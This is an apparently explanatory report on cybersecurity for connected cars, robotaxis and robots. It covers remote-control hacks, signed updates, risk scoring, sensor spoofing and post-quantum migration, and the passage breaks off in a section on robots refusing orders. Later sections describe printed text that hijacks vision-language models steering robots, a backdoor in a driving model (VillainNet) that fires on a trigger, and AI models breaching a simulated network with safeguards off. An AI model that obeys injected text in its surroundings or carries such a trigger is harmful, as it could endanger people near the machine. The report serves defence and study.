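In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek disabled a Jeep Cherokee's transmission from miles away while a Wired reporter, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a highway. They could also control the steering, brakes and accelerator, according to gHale (2026) in *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot*, though Wired reported that the steering control worked only in reverse. Under government pressure, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million American vehicles to update their software, Matthews (2015) reported in *Jeep Hack*. Six weeks later the company recalled another 7,810 vehicles. It knew of no injuries from misuse of the software, according to Fortune (2015).

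Ten years after the Jeep test, the Hungarian firm PCAutomotive showed it could control parts of a 2020 Nissan Leaf over the internet. The team could track the car, record conversations inside it, work the locks and lights, and turn the steering wheel even while the car was moving. It could not control the accelerator or brakes. New Mobility News' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* reports that Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures and that PCAutomotive had seen no sign of a fix.

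Many of the more recently discovered flaws have been in carmakers' online services. *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* (University of Gothenburg, 2026) describes a study of 413 flaws in automotive software reported between 2022 and 2024. McRae (2026) writes in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that more than a third were in outside apps, websites and cloud services. gHale reports that this share had nearly tripled since the previous decade. Part of the rise could reflect where researchers chose to look, and the count doesn't show how many of the flaws would let someone move a car.

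In November 2024, the researcher Sam Curry reported a flaw of this kind that let outsiders remotely start, stop, lock and unlock Subaru cars. SecurityWeek says Subaru fixed it within 24 hours. The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) describes a similar case, which Curry and Shubham Shah disclosed in November 2026. They could get into any customer's account on the affected servers of two car brands, then unlock that customer's connected car and start its engine. They tested this in the United States in February 2026, only on their own cars and those of consenting owners. Both systems were fixed about two hours after they reported it. Shah found a separate weakness in the same brands' Australian systems but gave no date for its repair.

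Unlocking a car and starting its engine helps a thief but doesn't make the car hit anyone. Online services matter more for a driverless car because they also send it trips. Even so, an intruder who could only send false trips would have no more control over the car than a rider has. The danger is much greater if the same service can also deliver driving commands or new software.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that nobody can hack into one of its cars and drive it remotely. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) objects that his statement leaves open how well Waymo protects the channel that carries its assistants' advice. Peña's claim is plausible for ordinary driving, since Waymo's staff have no general remote-driving function for an intruder to take over. But no company can rule out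 undiscovered flaws in its software, so a regulator should ask what testing supports the claim.

### What researchers have done to robots

Some robots on sale have had more basic weaknesses. Two researchers found that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree Robotics had shipped its Go1 robot dogs with an apparent backdoor, a hidden way in that let anyone spy on customers around the world, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

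In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four other Unitree models, including two humanoids, that could give an intruder complete control. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes their warning that one compromised robot could take over others nearby without human involvement. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

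In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of one of those humanoids. One could give an intruder full control of the computer that makes the robot walk. Unitree had corrected a related check in its online service in July, but The Hacker News could not confirm that any release of the robot's own software fixed the two flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

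The clearest demonstration of physical danger came in a live test for The Verge, when Makris remotely took control of a 200-pound (91 kg) Yarbo robot mower outside a family home in New York State and the reporter Sean Hollister lay down in its path. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* reports that Makris had mapped more than 11,000 of the company's devices, while Fox News says that roughly 6,000 robots were affected. The robots all shared the same password.

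Yarbo (2026) accepted the core findings, apologised, switched off the remote diagnostic connections involved and reset the passwords. Makris and Hollister were not convinced, partly because the company kept remote access for its own staff. In a later update, Yarbo gave each robot its own digital certificate and restricted commands to owners and people with explicit permission. These changes address the shared password, but Yarbo's own access is still a risk.

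### Research and crime

All these demonstrations were research. Criminals use electronic tools to steal cars, but there appears to be no public case of a criminal remotely steering someone else's car into people. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler said there had not been "a single real world incident" of unauthorised remote hacking of its vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. The former dealership worker in Austin did commit a crime, but could not drive the cars remotely.

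When intrusions are hard to notice, a lack of known crimes is weaker evidence that none occurred. The Hacker News reports that owners would have seen little sign of the intrusion disclosed in November 2026, and that the researchers did not say in either of their accounts whether anyone else had found the weakness. A maker that discovers such a flaw should therefore fix it and search its old records for earlier misuse.

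### Separating systems and authenticating commands

Srijita Basu, a researcher on the Gothenburg study, advises carmakers to keep the systems that control a vehicle strictly separate from entertainment and other connected systems. A carmaker can do this with a gateway, a small computer between the two groups. The gateway lets through a short list of messages, such as the car's speed for the dashboard display, and blocks the rest, so someone who takes over the music player can't send a steering command.

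A driverless car can't be completely isolated because it has to receive trip assignments, maps and software updates from outside. Its maker can still limit what each connection carries, so that the one for trips can deliver a destination but never a steering angle. A buyer should ask how steering, braking and acceleration are each protected, because the Leaf demonstration reached only one of the three.

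Authentication lets a computer check where a command came from. The sender attaches a short code, or tag, to each message:

tag = MAC(k, m, c)

Here MAC is a standard function called a message authentication code, k is a secret key that the sender and receiver share, m is the message and c is a counter that rises with every message. The receiver calculates its own tag and acts on the message only if that tag matches the one it received and the counter has risen. Changing the message changes the tag, and the counter prevents anyone from reusing an old command. If the tag is 64 bits long, the chance of guessing it at random is one in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion billion.

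These checks matter inside a vehicle as well as at its edge. Researchers at Georgia Tech found seven new flaws in CAN XL, a standard for connecting the computers in future cars. The standard doesn't provide a way into the vehicle, but someone who already controlled one of those computers could replace other computers' messages or take one of them offline. The team confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware on a test bench, not in a car on the road. According to Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026), one supplier has released a fix, and the team recommends message authentication and changes to the standard.

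A valid tag shows only that the sender had the key. If an intruder controls a computer that holds the key, any commands sent from it will carry valid tags. The receiving computer should also check whether that sender is allowed to give that kind of command.

### Protecting updates and keys

Software updates need stronger protection than single commands because an update can change every later decision the machine makes. The maker calculates a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the hash with a private key. The vehicle checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them, and rejects the update if the check fails. The vehicle should also refuse old versions, because an old release with a valid signature may contain a flaw that the maker has since fixed.

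Unitree's robots had a serious security weakness. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that the robots would accept the company's updates even if outsiders had altered them. The problem appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. Owners should ask Unitree whether it has since changed how it protects updates.

Signatures and tags protect a machine only if attackers can't get the keys used to create them. A maker should keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key, and require two people to approve each use. Each vehicle or robot should also have its own keys, stored in a protected chip. If someone extracts one machine's keys, the other machines remain safe, and the maker can cancel the stolen keys.

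A signature shows where the software came from but not whether it is safe. An insider with access to the release process can still send out a harmful update with a valid signature, so signing doesn't replace a second person's approval.

### Noticing intrusions and fixing flaws

Intrusion detection flags activity that doesn't fit a machine's normal pattern, such as a motion command from a computer that doesn't normally send them. It can catch attacks that other defences missed, but false alarms limit its use. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each run for 20 hours a day, one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving would mean 80 false alarms a day. An operator could reserve automatic stops for the clearest signs of intrusion and have staff review the rest. According to Georgia Tech, several attacks on the new standard were harder to detect than similar attacks on the old one.

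Outsiders find many of the flaws that makers miss. Under a disclosure programme, a company gives them someone to contact, promises not to sue those who follow its rules, and commits to a timetable for repairs. The companies in the two carmaker cases fixed their American systems within a day of a report. Yarbo, by contrast, admitted that its first response didn't reflect the seriousness of the findings, and it has since set up a security contact.

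Researchers and makers often disagree about when to publish security flaws. Makris published before Yarbo had fully repaired its robots, which may have put pressure on the company but could also have put owners at risk. A reasonable compromise is to tell owners promptly what could happen to their machines and withhold the method of attack until a fix is available. If a maker ignores the report, the researcher can take it to a regulator.

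Makers also need to keep fixing flaws for as long as people use the machine. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), which covers flaws from 2018 to 2024, argues that finding them during development isn't enough. Cars often stay in use for more than a decade, and their makers may not last that long. When the electric-car maker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, owners of its cars didn't know who would keep the cars' online services running.

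A city or fleet operator should have the maker commit in the contract to supplying security updates until a set date, and should have a plan for what happens afterwards. A private car could stay in use with its remote functions switched off, but a robotaxi depends on its connections, so its operator should retire it if nobody can keep them secure.

### Rating one threat

Makers decide which defences a vehicle needs by doing a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates each possible attack by its impact and feasibility. The usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, and using it helps makers meet UN Regulation 155. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) points out that the standard sets out the steps but doesn't fully define the ratings or how to assign them. Two competent teams could therefore rate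 the same vehicle differently.

Suppose the threat is that a driverless shuttle accepts an unauthorised motion command. The assessors first rate the impact on safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The shuttle could kill someone, so the safety impact is severe.

They then rate the attack's feasibility. One option in the standard gives points for five things an intruder would need, with more points for a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scores below are illustrative.

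| What an intruder would need | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity for access | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 38 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |

The controls against intrusion are separation, authenticated commands, signed updates and protected keys. The assessors should raise a score only if tests show the control works in the finished vehicle.

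Finally, they read the risk from a matrix. The standard lets each company choose its own matrix, but Annex H gives this example, in which 5 is the highest risk.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shuttle's risk is 5 before the controls and 2 after them. The software company itemis notes that an attack's feasibility doesn't affect the risk in the bottom row, where the damage is negligible. In the top row, feasibility makes a large difference, but even the hardest attack carries a risk above 1.

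To get the risk below 2, the maker would have to reduce the impact of an intrusion. An independent safety layer could stop the shuttle before it reaches anyone, so that a successful intrusion would strand the vehicle rather than kill someone. If the assessors rated that outcome as moderate, the risk would fall to 1. But the lower score is justified only if the intruder couldn't also switch off the safety layer, so the assessors need to rate an attack on that layer separately.

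The safety-testing company UL explains that ISO/SAE 21434 covers whether an attack is technically possible, regardless of the intruder's motive. This suits directed harm, because ramming attackers' motives have varied too much to predict reliably. It also means that a risk of 2 does not measure how likely an attack is. A small change in judgement can also change the result, since one more point before the controls would have lowered the risk from 5 to 4. A regulator should ask for the scores and the reasons behind them as well as the final number.

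### When one flaw affects a whole fleet

Another weakness of the matrix is that it can give an attack on one shuttle and an attack on 4,000 the same severity rating of 5, because a single death is enough for that rating. Fleet-wide compromise therefore needs a separate assessment of how many machines one stolen key, one employee account or one faulty update could affect.

Giving each car a separate key can greatly slow an intruder who wants to control many cars. If defeating each car's protection took a week, 4,000 cars with different keys would take about 77 years of work, compared with a week if they all shared one key. This comparison overstates the benefit of separate keys if intruders can automate the work, and keys in the cars offer less protection if the intruder takes over a central service that can command all the cars.

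The same weakness can also affect several companies. gHale notes that different carmakers often use computer chips from the same manufacturer. Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech warns that every device built to the CAN XL standard has the standard's flaws, though manufacturers still have time to fix them because few production vehicles use the standard yet.

The strongest argument for connected fleets is that the maker can repair them quickly. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler had to rely on owners to install an update or visit a dealer. A robotaxi operator can update its own cars and keep unrepaired ones off the road. Quick repair could outweigh the added exposure to intruders for an actively maintained fleet, but not for a robot that stays online after its maker stops sending updates.

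Operators can limit the damage by releasing software in stages. An operator with 4,000 cars could send an update to 40 of them, watch them for a day, and then continue. This delays urgent security fixes, so the operator needs a faster emergency procedure that still requires two people's approval. Central services should also be unable to switch off the cars' safety layers. An intruder might then strand a fleet but could not direct it at people.

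### AI-assisted intrusion

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attackers' use of AI since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these may have involved AI.

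These figures cover computer systems in general, and none shows an increase in attacks on vehicles. But carmakers and robot makers run the same kinds of servers as other companies, and some of their weaknesses have been very basic. Basu was surprised to find problems such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation. Persistent automated attacks are likely to expose such mistakes sooner.

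In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no active defenders, and the models had their safeguards turned off and extra access at the start because of a setup error. A well-monitored company would be a harder target, but at that cost an attacker could afford many attempts.

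A TARA from before 2026 may therefore overstate the difficulty of an attack. Suppose AI cut the time needed to attack the protected shuttle from six months to one and let a proficient person do what used to require an expert. The time score would fall from 17 to 4 and the skill score from 6 to 3, so the total would fall from 38 to 22. Feasibility would rise from very low to low, and the risk from 2 to 3, without any change to the shuttle. Makers should repeat their assessments when attackers' tools improve as well as when the vehicle changes.

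Defenders can use AI too, and makers can search their own software for flaws before release. But rushed fixes can introduce new faults. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. A faulty update to a vehicle's braking software could injure someone, so even urgent changes need a short test on a closed track or in simulation.

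### Replacing cryptography in machines already on the road

Vehicles and robots depend on cryptography to recognise genuine commands and updates. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and says there is no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027.

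Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a report that one widely used standard remains unbroken. Vehicle makers can't yet tell from public information whether the weaknesses affect their products, but they can list every place where their machines use cryptography and ask their national cybersecurity agency for advice.

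This is more urgent for vehicles and robots than for phones because they stay in service longer. A delivery robot or shuttle sold in 2026 could still be working in 2036. If someone learned to forge the maker's signature in that time, the machine could accept a harmful update as genuine. The maker might also be unable to repair it remotely, because the machine could no longer distinguish the maker's updates from false ones. Makers should therefore start by replacing the method for verifying updates, while the old signatures can still be trusted.

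Post-quantum signatures are larger than older ones. A common older signature is 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, is 2,420 bytes. The extra size hardly matters for a software update of several hundred megabytes. It would matter for the very short messages between a car's computers, but those can use secret-key tags instead of signatures. Older hardware is the hardest problem, because some chips have the verification method or the maker's public key permanently built in.

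The security of the new standards is also somewhat uncertain. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, on which ML-DSA is based. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found that the attack doesn't break ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

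A maker can reduce its dependence on any one method by signing each update with both an old and a new method and having the machine require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both methods. Another option for updates is a hash-based signature, which is larger or harder to manage but doesn't rely on lattice mathematics. Buyers should now require that the maker can replace both the algorithms and the keys during the machine's life. Owners of machines already in use that can't be changed this way should plan to replace the affected computer, or to disconnect or retire the machine if its signatures stop being safe.

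## Guarding against false signs, signals and sensor readings

Digital signatures let a vehicle reject software that its maker did not approve, but most of what its sensors pick up carries no signature. A camera records every sign in view, regardless of who put it there. An attacker can therefore feed a machine false signals or scenes, which is called spoofing, without breaking into its systems.

### What each sensor contributes

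Self-driving cars combine several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Most details in the table come from Khan, Islam and Hasan's *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensors.

| Source | What it provides | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colours, shapes, lane markings and the words on signs | Darkness and glare; distances are only estimates |
| Lidar | Precise distances and three-dimensional shapes | Fog, heavy rain and snow; can't read most signs |
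| Radar | Distance and speed, even in fog or rain | Little detail |
| Satellite positioning | Location on the map | Errors of several metres; no information about people nearby |
| Wheel and motion sensors | Distance travelled, turning and acceleration | Small errors that add up |

Combining these sources is called sensor fusion. In early fusion, software merges the raw or lightly processed readings and then looks for objects. In late fusion, separate programs find objects in each sensor's data, and another program matches the results. Late fusion makes it easier to see which sensor's results differ from the others.

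### What researchers have shown

Researchers have made lidar detect objects that were not there, mostly in simulation or by altering recorded data. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) also describes low-speed tests with real lidar in clear, dry weather.

Researchers have also tried to hide real objects. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested altered stop and speed-limit signs on four commercial car models. The alterations had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, but in the other two they hid the sign every time.

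In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) studied false positions by altering the satellite data in recordings of real drives, rather than by sending false signals to a moving car.

Printed words can mislead AI models that interpret both images and language. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes successful tests on driving photographs, in drone simulators and on a small robot car. The researchers used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL, so their highest success rate for driving, 81.8%, can't be applied to robotaxis. The finding may become more relevant to cars because, according to Aldeen and colleagues, Waymo and Nvidia have both developed similar models for driving.

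Someone can also plant a dormant fault in a driving model during its development. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that one such fault, VillainNet, worked 99% of the time once the right conditions triggered it, but mentions no test on a road vehicle. The fault hides in one part of a model that switches among a vast number of interchangeable parts. The article names no robotaxi with this design, so its claim that the fault could affect any AI-run self-driving vehicle goes further than its evidence.

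### Cross-checking different sensors

The simplest defence is to compare two sensors that measure the same thing in different ways. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, did this on a model car with a depth camera and lidar. Their software leaves the camera's distance reading alone while the two sensors agree. As they diverge, it gives more weight to a corrected distance, which it predicts from recent readings. In simplified form, the weight is:

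w = (|c − l| − L) / (H − L), kept between 0 and 1

Here c is the camera's distance reading, l is the lidar's, L is the largest gap between them that the software ignores, and H is the gap at which it uses only the corrected distance. Suppose L is 0.5 metres and H is 1.5 metres. If the camera measures an obstacle at 10 metres and the lidar measures it at 9, the gap is 1 metre and w is 0.5. The software then uses a distance halfway between the camera's reading and the corrected one.

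When the researchers badly corrupted the camera data, this method had about 35% less error than the best alternative they tried. The car also stopped more reliably at a stop sign. But it drove indoors at no more than 2 metres per second (7 km/h), so the result is only weak evidence about city streets.

The formula also can't detect an error when both sensors give the same wrong distance, because the gap between their readings is zero, so the software passes the error on. Even when the sensors disagree, two readings alone can't show which is wrong. A third sensor can help, and *Seeing is Deceiving* proposes a thermal camera, though its researchers had not yet tested one in a complete driving system.

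Cross-checking sensors is dangerous if the car uses it to discard objects. At night, a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, and a rule requiring both sensors to agree would make the car ignore a real person. The car should treat a possible person as real until it has good evidence otherwise.

### Does sensor fusion settle the problem?

Supporters of sensor fusion argue that an attacker would have to fool several kinds of sensor at once. An object missing from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. In *SoK*, another survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers and agree that fusion seriously hinders attacks on a single sensor. But they found that researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system with fusion. The other 55 results may exaggerate the danger to a modern robotaxi, and four attacks are too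 few to show that fusion is enough protection.

Fusion can also depend too heavily on one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five camera-radar systems on recorded driving data. Corrupted camera images seriously reduced the systems' accuracy even though the radar data were intact. Corrupted radar data did less damage, largely because the systems drew most of their information from the camera. The researchers recommend that a car estimate each sensor's reliability as it drives and rely less on one that seems to be failing.

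A more basic problem is that several sensors can fail for the same reason. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters. If their misses are independent, both miss a person once in a million encounters. If one miss in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, both miss a person about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

Ordinary problems such as thick fog, dirty sensor covers or a failed power supply can affect several sensors at once. Other shared causes come from the design. Zhang and colleagues point out that some vehicles use satellite positioning to correct lidar readings for the car's own movement, so a false position can distort the lidar data too. Two detection programs may also miss the same things if their developers trained them on similar examples. Khan and colleagues showed that false inputs to two sensors could together make fusion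 software accept an object that wasn't there, but they showed this only in simulation.

Fusion makes deception harder but does not always prevent it. A maker should list everything its sensors share, including power, clocks, software and training data, and test what happens when each shared part fails. This matters most for an independent safety layer that shares sensors with the main system.

### Tracking objects over time

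Real objects usually move smoothly, while false ones may appear suddenly or jump around. A car can therefore compare each new lidar scan with a prediction based on previous scans.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea by adding false objects to recorded driving data. Its software groups nearby lidar points, predicts where each group should be in the next scan, and flags any group that doesn't match. The paper also retested a method from *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), which had reported catching 98% of false vehicles. The table compares the two methods on false objects made of many lidar points.

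| Result | Newer method | Older method, retested |
|---|---|---|
| False cars caught | 97% | 98–99% |
| False pedestrians caught | 95% | 48–57% |
| Genuine scans wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 20–21% |

The older method's 98% was accurate for cars but gave little indication of how well the method worked on smaller objects. The newer method also did somewhat worse on false cars made of only a few points, catching 85% of them and wrongly flagging 9.3% of genuine scans.

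Even the lower false-alarm rate of 4.5% is high for a moving car, because at ten scans a second it would mean 27 wrongly flagged scans a minute. The delay is a bigger obstacle. The method took 2.1 seconds to run, and a car at 40 km/h travels 23 metres in that time. A faster version took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the original accuracy. The method also detects only added objects, so it would miss the disappearance of a real pedestrian from the scan.

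A simpler approach is for the car to brake hard only after it has detected an object for a short time. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) propose this in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, based on simulations of a car that relied on lidar. False obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three quarters of those cases the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so waiting that long would have prevented most of the false alarms.

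But the car would also wait before braking for a real person, which at 40 km/h would lengthen its stopping distance from 12 to about 15 metres. It could instead start slowing at once and brake fully if the object persists or a second sensor detects it. If the object is already close, the car should brake fully without waiting.

Cars that remember the signs they detect are harder to attack by hiding signs. Wang and colleagues found that commercial cars often remember a sign until they have passed it, which probably explains why so many attempts to hide signs failed. If a car checks for a sign 20 times as it approaches, and each check has an independent 90% chance of missing it, the chance that every check misses it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But memory makes false signs more effective, because the car can remember a false sign after detecting it only once. If each of the 20 checks has an independent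 10% chance of detecting a false sign as real, the car will accept it at least once in about 88% of approaches. Carmakers can reduce this problem by comparing remembered signs with a map.

### Comparing position with maps and wheel motion

A false position could send a car down the wrong street or make it ignore a geofence. The car can detect large errors by comparing the distance it has moved according to satellite positioning with the distance calculated from its wheel rotations.

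Gradual errors are harder to catch. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) explain in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* that each satellite reading can look plausible while the gap between the satellite readings and the vehicle's motion slowly grows. Their detector therefore tracks how the gap changes over time.

If a false position drifts by 0.1 metres a second, the error is too small to notice after one second but reaches 6 metres after a minute. A 1% wheel-sensor error from worn tyres would produce the same gap in a car travelling at 36 km/h, which covers 600 metres in a minute. To tell the two causes apart, the car needs another source, such as lidar measurements of buildings that it can match to a stored map.

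Aldeen and colleagues tested a different check, which compares the manoeuvre indicated by satellite data and the map with what the camera and motion sensors record. The system raises an alarm if, for example, the first pair indicates a left turn and the second a right turn. It caught all 10 false turns and all 20 cases in which a stationary car appeared to move. Two versions of the system caught 53 and 56 of the 60 cases in which the satellite position froze while the car was moving.

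These are good results, but ten false turns is a small sample. Even with no misses in ten independent trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The models also misidentified about 5% of manoeuvres in the validation drives, which could cause false alarms. The researchers suggest that the system would withstand simultaneous attacks on the camera and satellite receiver, but they did not test this.

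The check also needs a lot of computing power. Each run of the AI model took about half a second on a data-centre processor and required 14 to 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. The researchers saved time by running the model on only 14% of the driving clips, mainly when the car's motion changed or the sources disagreed. They say the system still needs a smaller model before it could run on ordinary vehicle hardware.

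Signal authentication would catch some false positions earlier. Europe's Galileo satellites now send data that receivers can use to confirm a signal is genuine. According to Aldeen and colleagues, most self-driving vehicles have older receivers that can't use this data. Buyers should therefore ask for compatible receivers in new vehicles.

### Treating text as information

A car's software should treat the text around it as information about the scene, never as an order that replaces its instructions or safety rules. It can't ignore all text, because a "Road closed" sign may warn of a real danger.

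In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a way to separate useful text from misleading text. One AI model lists the text and symbols in an image, a second judges whether each is a legitimate warning or an attempt to divert the machine from its task, and a third plans the action. In tests on image editing and simulated robot tasks, misleading text changed the plan in about 2.5% of cases on average, and most of the models still followed more than 95% of useful warnings. A simple filter for the image-editing model blocked all the misleading text but also all the useful warnings.

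The researchers also tried the system on a robot arm and on edited street photographs. The arm followed a handwritten warning about wet paint and ignored irrelevant words in a nearby artwork. These were single demonstrations, so they don't establish an error rate for real robots.

Using three models in turn also takes longer. If each took half a second, a car at 40 km/h would travel about 17 metres before it had an answer. That delay may be acceptable for choosing a route around a closed road, but it is too long for emergency braking.

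More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices and found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model better at resisting misleading text.

A stricter rule would let text make a vehicle more cautious but never less. A "Road closed" sign could stop a car, but a "Safe to proceed" sign could not make it drive toward a person its sensors had detected. The drawback is that the car would need confirmation from an updated map or a remote assistant before following a genuine detour sign into a normally forbidden lane. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz plan to study ways to authenticate text instructions, which could eventually make such cases easier to handle.

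### Vetting training data and models

Cross-checks during driving may not reveal a dormant fault, because the sensors work properly and the model processes their readings incorrectly. Developers need to control who can add training data or change a model, and keep a record of each change. They should also test the finished model on examples that the training team could not alter.

Testing alone can't rule out a fault like VillainNet. Georgia Tech estimates that finding it would take 66 times as much computing power and time as an ordinary check, and the model could have as many as 10 quintillion configurations. A manufacturer could instead limit the vehicle to a small number of configurations, say 20, and test each thoroughly. The model would adapt less well to changing conditions, but a vehicle that carries people doesn't need so many configurations.

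Another protection is a separate backup model that can take over when the vehicle detects tampering. In a physical test described in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers tampered with a vehicle's software while it was moving. The vehicle switched to a trusted backup for detecting objects and stopped at a stop sign ten seconds later. A dormant fault may go undetected, so an independent safety layer should check the planned path continuously.

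### Slowing down when sources disagree

A car needs rules for what to do when its sources conflict. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives simple rules for a self-driving racing car. The car makes an emergency stop if it loses its motion sensor, its wheel-speed readings or both of its position sources. If it loses only an extra speed sensor, it continues in a restricted mode.

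These rules cover missing signals, but a false signal that arrives on time would still count as valid. A road vehicle also needs rules, such as those below, for handling conflicting signals.

| Situation | Cautious response |
|---|---|
| All sources agree | Drive normally |
| One position source disagrees with the rest | Slow down and stop relying on that source |
| One sensor detects a person and another does not | Treat the person as real and slow down |
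| Too few reliable sources remain | Stop, away from traffic if possible |

Slowing down gives the sensors more time to resolve the conflict and shortens the stopping distance.

Slowing down or stopping when sensors disagree causes unnecessary delays, and people could exploit the rule to obstruct traffic. Makers should therefore report how often their cars do this and how many of those cases were false alarms. Cities need the second figure to tell whether a car is careful or has poor sensors.

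### A wrong stop and a chosen victim

Making a car stop is much easier than making it hit a particular person. One convincing false obstacle may be enough to trigger the brakes, because the car is designed to be cautious. In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, false obstacles mostly caused needless braking, which risked rear-end crashes.

Hiding a real obstacle is more dangerous. In the same simulations, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision when the car ahead briefly vanished from the lidar data. But the simulated car had no second type of sensor to detect what the lidar missed, and it hit whatever happened to be in front.

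A car could be made to hit a chosen person only if it was heading toward them, none of its sensors detected them in time for it to stop, and any independent safety layer also failed to stop it. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a sensor attack causes harm only if the resulting error persists through every later stage of the driving system. None of the tests described here made a robotaxi hit a chosen person.

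An attacker with no particular victim in mind would face fewer obstacles, since a missed stop sign could endanger whoever was crossing. A safety test should therefore record whether the car slowed, whether it stopped safely, and how close it came to a person, as well as whether the false input fooled a sensor.

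## Making robots refuse harmful orders and limiting their force

A robot with accurate sensors and secure software can still receive a harmful order from someone it is supposed to obey. Unlike a robotaxi, a general-purpose robot takes orders in ordinary language, so its maker has to give it a way to refuse some of them. The maker can also limit the robot's speed and force, which gives people some protection when it fails to refuse a harmful order.

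### How an instruction becomes a movement

Some robots use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan their actions. The model receives the user's request, a description of the surroundings and a list of functions the robot can perform, such as going to a place or inspecting an object. It combines those functions into a plan, and conventional control software carries out each step.

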